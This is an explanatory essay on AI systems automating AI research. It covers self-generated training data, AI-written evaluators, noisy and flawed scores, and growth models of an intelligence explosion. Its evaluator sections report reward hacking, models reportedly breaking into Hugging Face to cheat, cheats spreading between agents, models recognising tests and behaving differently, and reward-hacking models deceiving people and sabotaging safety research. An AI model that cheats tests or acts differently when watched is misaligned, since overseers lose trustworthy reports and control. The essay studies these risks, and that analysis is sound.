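A model can write thousands of problems with solutions, a filter can discard the bad ones, and the next model can train on the rest. Results on PostTrainBench suggest how much this can help. In March, an agent running GLM-4.7 scored 7.5%, no better than the base models without further training. An agent running the same model scored 33.4% with ANDES, a tool that generates training data and uses diagnostic reports to decide what to generate next. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

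A practice environment is a task with the tools to attempt it and an automatic way to score the result. Building one by hand is slow. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the building of environments for practicing how to train other models, a skill that matters directly to the loop.

Their pipeline searched three years of conference papers and an evaluation platform for usable datasets. Agents then located the data, reproduced each evaluation and checked that it ran. The pipeline dropped tasks with unstable scores and tasks on which a small model did about as well as a much stronger one. That left 281 of 547 candidate environments.

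Frontier models then attempted the tasks, with extra guidance to avoid common mistakes. The team threw out attempts that cheated or brought no measurable improvement, which left 324 sessions. Fine-tuning on records of these sessions raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on PostTrainBench from 13.1% to 30.0%. This put it level with GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in the team's own set-up.

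That is a large gain from a few hundred examples, but the examples came from frontier models, so the smaller model was catching up with stronger ones. This doesn't show whether a frontier model could improve itself in the same way, because it has no stronger model to copy. It would have to learn from its own successful attempts, and identifying those depends on the environment scoring attempts correctly.

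### Do gains on small models carry over to large ones?

Most of these results come from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the ones companies sell. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or harm it.

To see how this could mislead an automated search, write the compute multiplier of a change as

*m*(*C*) = *k* × (*C* / *C*₀)^*d*

where *C*₀ is the compute used in the small test, *C* is the compute used in the real run, *k* is the gain in the small test, and *d* describes how the gain changes with scale. Suppose the real run uses a million times as much compute. A change with *k* = 1.5 and *d* = −0.05 looks excellent in the test, but at full scale its multiplier is 0.75, equivalent to losing a quarter of the compute. A change with *k* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05 looks harmful, yet at full scale it is worth 1.8 times the compute. An agent that sees only the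 small test would keep the harmful change and reject the useful one.

This problem mostly doesn't affect kernels, because engineers can time them on the same chips and matrix sizes that the real run will use. For optimisers, the best evidence of transfer is Muon. It first appeared as the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers later used it to train two frontier-scale models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But people invented Muon, and none of the four records credited to agents has a comparable history.

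Some gains also appear to grow with scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* summarises experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which efficiency gains grew as models used more compute. METR notes that the biggest gains came from ideas whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. But the field kept these ideas because they worked at scale, so they are weak evidence about the average speedrun trick. Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the methods its agents found would scale, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong result did not scale cleanly.

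The evidence for post-training is even more limited, since the largest models in PostTrainBench have about four billion parameters. A company can test which gains hold at larger scales by repeating the promising experiments on progressively larger models, but each repetition takes more compute than the last.

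## What happens when AI systems also build the tests that judge them?

AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that score highest, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did to score well. Both need an evaluator, which is anything that scores a model or a proposed change, such as a test, a benchmark, a reward model or another AI acting as judge. The evaluator's scores determine which changes a company keeps and what training rewards in the next model. Overrating a useless change wastes some effort, but overrating bad behaviour during training teaches the next model to behave that way.

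People have traditionally written evaluators by hand, which is slow, and most real tasks don't come with one. AI systems now help write evaluators and sometimes act as evaluators themselves.

### Kinds of evaluator

An executable check is a program that runs the work and returns a pass or a fail. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the language model GLM-5.2 write such checks for agent tasks without seeing any solution, then compared the verdicts with those of the official tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the checks scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on software bugs, but only 0.47 on work in a command-line terminal. When the checks were wrong, they mostly rejected correct work, which is less harmful in a training loop than rewarding bad work. The team also improved its check-writing system in a 32-round loop. A model or the researchers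 proposed one edit at a time, and only four edits were kept.

A reward model learns to predict which answers people would prefer, so that training can continue without asking them each time. In *Reward Engine* (2026), an AI system builds the reward, tests it on counterexamples, repairs it and then keeps it fixed during use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes research finding that if training pushes too hard on a learned reward, answers can improve for a while and then get worse, even though the score keeps rising.

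An AI judge is a language model with instructions to grade. In the study that made the method popular, judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Rubrics narrow the judge's discretion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models propose scoring criteria and a further step merges them into a checklist. Ordinary code then checks the criteria that have a definite answer, and a judge handles the rest. (AI judges also lie behind some of the productivity figures that companies publish.)

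A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing whole models. Agents can assemble the tasks, as they did for the 281 environments in RSI-Dojo.

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because they cannot accept a false proof, followed by tests that run the code, then learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. Across the papers they surveyed, systems with more reliable evaluators improved themselves more, though the team noticed this pattern and did not measure it. In *RecurSE* (2026), for example, a learned judge that trained on its own verdicts got better for a while, then stopped improving and did worse on unfamiliar material.

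### The cost of a noisy score

Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes to a model. Their true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. The evaluator scores each change as its true effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of *s*, and the system keeps the change with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), because they combine true effects and noise. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of that top score is real, so

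expected true gain = 3.24 / √(1 + *s*²)

Halving the noise from *s* = 2 to *s* = 1 raises the expected gain per round from about 1.45 to about 2.29, a 58% increase, without any improvement in the ideas. To get the same increase without reducing the noise, the system would need true effects with a spread about 30% wider, or it would have to test about four million changes of the same quality instead of 1,000.

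Repeating each test takes far fewer runs. The average of four runs has half the random noise of one run, so testing 1,000 changes four times each is enough to reach 2.29. Testing 4,000 different changes once each would give only about 1.6. This helps explain why the stronger agents in Prime Intellect's optimiser contest repeated their borderline experiments.

Noise in the evaluator also inflates the winning change's score. With *s* = 2, that score averages about 7.2, five times the change's true gain. A company that added up such scores would greatly overestimate how fast its models were improving.

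### When the score has a flaw

Repeating a test doesn't correct a systematic flaw, because the flaw raises the score every time. Suppose one change in 1,000 has no real effect but always gets the highest score because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Everything else is as before, with *s* = 1.

| Changes tried | Expected gain without the flaw | Chance of hitting the flaw | Expected gain with the flaw |
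|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Trying more changes helps when a test's score is only noisy, but it makes the result worse when the test has an exploitable flaw. A person who tries a hundred changes might never hit the flaw, while a group of AI agents that tries ten thousand almost certainly will.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Flaws are common even in tests that experts have reviewed. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified was made from 500 tasks that passed this screening, yet a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

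An AI system can also pass a test and still fall well short of doing the job. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases of reward hacking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of frontier AI development. In a 2025 METR test, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs, and in 70% when the prompt asked it not to. Cursor, which makes coding software, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on another software benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks,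 apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Two of the comparisons Rogero cites found that they generally do, though each had one company's models as an exception. A third found the opposite. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated.

Cheating also spoils the measurements that outsiders rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's time-horizon tasks that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

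Flaws in a benchmark matter more when it is saturated, because most models then score close to the maximum and the differences between them are small enough for errors in the tests to decide the ranking. The 26 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified make up 5.2% of the benchmark, so two models that score 94% and 97% might differ only in how many wrong fixes the tests let through. METR says in the title of one post that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure".

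### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents do research in teams, they read each other's work, so a cheat that only one of them would have found can spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The agents were told not to write code to fit the test, so they could pass only by cheating. They were also told to stop and explain if they could not finish.

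Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence telling teams that any program that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

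Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record added that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Two explanations fit these results. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed their behaviour so much. The record also gives them code that passes a test no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. If the second explanation is right, a company should remove rejected cheats from the record, though Vaid has not tested this.

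Cheating only partly carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. When the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

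These rates are not estimates for ordinary research, because every task contained an impossible test and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the archive of past experiments that made Claude much better at choosing new ones is also a shared record, so one accepted cheat could reach every agent that reads it.

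### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a safety test and behave differently, which makes the result less reliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of the real ones. Much of this difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

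In November 2026, METR published a related study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake. A model with this ability could in principle behave well only when its behaviour is being tested.

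Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, such as running into a warning or a restriction halfway through a task. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A wrong description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

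A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

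cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse as a result. If the effect can go either way, adding a fixed margin of safety can't correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

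### From one generation to the next

An error in an evaluator can outlast the model it first affected. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), says that in training, its new models first learn from good answers "written by humans or existing models". If a faulty reward shaped those existing models, their answers can pass the effects of that reward on to the new model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest documented case, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

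The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex.

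OpenAI did not train a second GPT-5.5 without the affected examples, so it cannot say exactly how much of the habit came through them. It is still worrying that the company first noticed the pattern in November but had not found the cause when the next model's training began. A strange word is among the easiest errors to search for, and a reward that slightly favoured overconfident research reports would be much harder to notice.

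Training on one task can also lead to more serious misbehaviour outside it. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to reward hack during training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. But this happened within a single model's training, not from one generation of models to the next.

Chan and colleagues go further and argue that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. The worry is greatest when one model grades the training data for the next, which then grades data for the one after. If they all share a blind spot, none will correct it. Chen and colleagues describe a version of this within a single model, where basing the reward on the model's own confidence strengthens its most confident mistakes. It has been argued but not shown that such errors would build up over several generations until people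 lost control of the process. Vaid likewise leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm once it enters a shared memory or a training set.

### Keeping evaluators reliable

Computers can check the results of some of the work most useful to the loop, such as writing kernels. Chan and colleagues note that agents doing AI R&D can quickly test many of their own changes, but they leave open how widely this kind of feedback works in other fields. These tests also cover only what someone chose to test, so a kernel can pass tests of correctness and speed and still not be worth having.

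Held-out tests, which the agents never see, catch many flaws that visible tests miss. In the selection example with *s* = 2, an independent second test of the winner would give an average score of 1.45 instead of 7.2. It would also catch a cheat, unless it shared the first test's flaw. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings should also come early, because when an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had. A held-out test becomes less useful with repeated use, because a system that keeps whatever passes also selects for work that exploits that test's flaws.

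Conversations from real use can make tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The unreleased model also didn't show signs of recognising a test much more often than a model in real use. But the method underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that automated methods can also make artificial tests harder to distinguish from real use.

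Code already waits for human review, but people can audit a sample even when there is far too much work to read. If 1% of accepted changes are cheats, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the agents produced ten thousand changes or ten million. If only one in 100,000 is a cheat, the sample must include about 300,000 changes to have the same chance. The auditor also has to recognise the cheat, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced.

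Even a little outside checking may help a lot. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The revisions changed less and less, and mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the revisions more substantial again. They conclude that fully closed loops degrade, that no practical system has to run one, and that nobody yet knows how little outside checking is enough.

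## When does the loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

Even with perfect evaluators, the loop could slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Most economists who study the loop start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

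Here *A* is software quality, meaning how much a company gets out of its chips. If this year's models match last year's performance with a third of the training compute, *A* has tripled. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* rises, and *E* is research labour, counted as the effective number of researchers.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have trouble coordinating.

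The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

With a fixed staff, every doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*β*. If *β* is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

A company can avoid this slowdown by adding researchers. To keep *A* growing at a steady rate, *E*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*, which happens when *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2, doubling the research labour eventually quadruples software quality. One can therefore measure *r* by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research labour.

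Once AI systems do all the research, better software supplies the labour itself. If *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so *E* doubles too. Writing *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

When *λ* is larger than *β*, *r* is above 1, and progress accelerates because the growth rate rises with *A*. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. In the earlier example of machines that design their successors, each doubling took either 1.5 or 3 times as much work as the one before, so *r* was about 1.7 or 0.6.

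The step from *A* to *E* is less certain if *A* measures training efficiency. A higher *A* then gives a company smarter models instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues have to assume that smarter models add researchers in the same proportion, which they call potentially questionable.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, each the average of estimates for three fields of AI. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software alone currently improves training efficiency. The table compares their case with one in which *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 1.

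| | *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 115% |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| Time for all nine doublings | 17 months | 75 months |

In the accelerating case, software becomes 512 times as good in about 17 months, which is nine doublings. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. In the fading case, software improves about ninefold in the same 17 months.

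Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on the ratio of *λ* to *β*, and how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. A *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep the factor below 2. If *λ* is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, progress still accelerates, but it takes 23 months to become ten times as fast.

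The starting pace also matters. Both cases begin at today's pace, but full automation would probably suddenly increase research labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that software quality might then double every month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, so even a fading loop could outpace a slow regulator.

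### Estimates of *r*

There is good evidence that *β* is above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, looked at fields including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, it found that keeping progress at the same rate has taken substantially more research labour over time.

Bloom and his colleagues showed that a fixed research staff would make slower and slower progress, but that does not settle whether a fully automated loop would fade, because its staff grows. Computer chips, for example, have needed ever more research to improve, yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative R&D spending. They warn that this figure may be somewhat too high. It counts spending on equipment as well as people,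 so the return to labour alone would be lower.

The main estimates of *r* for AI software come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing, and measured its results using existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

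The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so either a fade or a rapid acceleration is possible in both.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort at companies that publish little, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, staff grew by a factor of about 2.3, compute spending by about 3.7, and software efficiency by about 3. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, which is below the threshold, while all three central estimates based on papers are above it.

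Each measure of effort leaves out some relevant research. A count of language papers, for example, omits the computer vision work that inspired residual connections, which language models rely on. A count of OpenAI's staff omits the academic research they read and use. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic work would raise *r*, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies.

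The measure of results is no better. The researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years for each field, so they had to assume that software improved steadily. If reasoning models sped up progress, a single average would not show it.

### Why *r* might be lower or higher

Compute grew rapidly over the years these estimates cover, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from larger computers. The Transformer, for example, would have helped little if compute had stayed fixed, because its benefits grow with scale. Each jump in compute may also have made new easy improvements available, which would not happen in a loop running on a fixed number of chips.

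Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability equals *T* multiplied by whichever is smaller, *A* or *T*. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*, and after that they add nothing until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, people or agents might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

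Research may need more experiment compute as well as more labour, in which case Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction lowers all their estimates to below 1.

Other omissions push the estimates down. Most estimates cover only pretraining, leaving out post-training and the tools and instructions that turn a model into an agent. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold a year for everything together. At the tenfold rate, the same research effort would have produced about twice as many doublings, so *r* would be about twice as high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, but adds that they ignored gains that appear only at large scale. Accounting for those gains would lower *r*.

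The model also treats improvements in AI systems as adding more researchers, whereas most people picture an intelligence explosion as AI systems getting smarter. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one brilliant one, so smarter systems could add more research labour than the model assumes. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than software efficiency, so *r* would be lower if it measured progress by intelligence.

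Ho and Whitfill conclude that further statistics on the existing data will not settle much, and that the field needs experiments. They propose three:

- Change the algorithms and the training data separately, to find out how much software progress really comes from better data. A large share for data would make them less confident in a software-driven explosion, though AI systems might also learn to improve the data.
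- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

The last of these needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it properly.

### The case for a software-driven explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion could happen even if the supply of chips stopped growing when AI systems took over all AI research. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run a huge number of copies.

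Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate enough text to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The company can produce on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to eight hours. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers that frontier companies employ.

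This assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computation to run as today's. Eth and Davidson point out that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. But the computation needed would fall as software improved, so this would delay the increase in research labour more than prevent it.

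To find out whether progress would then keep speeding up, Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. Many of these came from Epoch AI, which had written on the question in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
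| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson trust the computer vision figure most because it is the closest to frontier AI. They raise it by up to a factor of two for post-training and similar improvements, and by up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Because chips are fixed in their scenario, they then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

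They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under these conditions, but that nobody can be confident either way. That is a fair reading, since the range extends well above and below 1. The estimate for computer vision comes from data, but the adjustments up and down are guesses, and each is large enough to move the result across that threshold. Their argument makes an explosion hard to dismiss, but it is a weak basis for estimating how likely one is.

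### Partial automation and several loops

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 applies only when AI systems do all the research, which is not yet the case. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a condition that also covers partial automation.

Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on how much a 1% rise in software quality, *A*, increases the speed of progress, d*A*/d*t*. The rise can act through several loops, and their effects add up. If the total is more than 1%, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1%, progress fades unless staff, compute or other outside inputs grow.

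One loop runs directly from existing software to new discoveries. In the growth equation, it contributes (1 − *β*)%, which is close to zero when *β* is about 1. In the core loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research yields better algorithms. The core loop's strength is the product of the strengths of these steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop.

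Suppose that a 1% rise in *A* raises effective research labour by *f*%. The core loop then contributes *λf*%, and progress accelerates when

(1 − *β*) + *λf* > 1, which is the same as *r* × *f* > 1

In the earlier model, full automation means *f* = 1. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39, *f* has to be at least 0.72 for progress to accelerate. If people still do so much of the work that *f* is only 0.5, progress fades even though *r* is favourable.

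Other loops can keep a core loop going when it would fade alone, even if they would fade alone too. For example, agents that make models cheaper to run let a company run more agents, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how close the core loop is to the threshold. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 has corresponded to a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

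For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, research would have become about nine times as productive.

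The comparison suggests that the loop is close to the threshold but not yet past it. If software efficiency had risen tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be past it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true figure is twofold, the gain per point is only about 4%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit seems to have grown during that time. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the value of each further point may be rising towards the threshold.

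Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. They ask companies to publish the missing numbers: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Accelerations that stop

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay there, because the strength of each step can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI systems speed up one part of the work until another part limits the overall pace.

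Suppose a training run splits its compute evenly between two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. If they cut that process's compute by a factor of 100, the run still needs slightly more than half as much compute as before. Overall efficiency almost doubles, and further work on the same process gains almost nothing. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel had a similar limit, because it sped up only a small part of Gemini's training.

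Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A kernel that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Agents do best on tasks with quick, clear scores, and the gains on those tasks may run out soonest.

A METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. This was one small optimisation task, and a newer model's results might level off at higher spending, but the result suggests that extra spending on agents soon brings little further progress unless the agents improve.

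An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code while progress elsewhere stays slow because it needs data that is hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything at once. Narrow progress could spread, though, if agents discovered an algorithm that let models learn new tasks from very little data.

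Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR, reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these reasons and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also point to a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the tasks that are hard to automate, though nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

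### Why progress cannot become infinite

Taken literally, the growth equation implies that progress becomes infinitely fast in a finite time whenever *r* stays above 1, which is absurd. In Chan and colleagues' case, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months and infinitely fast less than two months later.

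The equation predicts this because it places no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a parameter for this limit to the standard model. Economists have also tested the equation mostly on growth of a few percent a year, so it may fail well before growth becomes infinite.

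*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the infinity as a sign that the model must break down before reaching it, as physicists often do with infinities in their models. The equation can still describe a long stretch of progress before then, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of an animal population well even though the population eventually runs out of food.

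Ord also shows that progress can outrun every exponential without ever becoming infinite at a particular date. He replaces the power of *A* in the growth equation with a slightly weaker feedback:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log(*A*)

The growth rate still rises as *A* rises, but slowly enough that *A* stays finite at every date. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals. An institution would hardly notice the difference between this and a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date. *A* could reach infinity only if the delay between rounds of improvement shrank towards zero, which no real process can do.

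If the number of chips is fixed, *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software can only get so much out of them. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research. Companies will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain uses from birth to adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

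How far software can improve matters as much as the starting value of *r*. If *r* stays at 1.39 for only four doublings, software becomes 16 times as good in about a year, and progress is then about three times as fast as today. Five more doublings at the same *r* would take less than five months and bring progress to about eleven times today's pace.

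## Can research speed up without more computing power for experiments?

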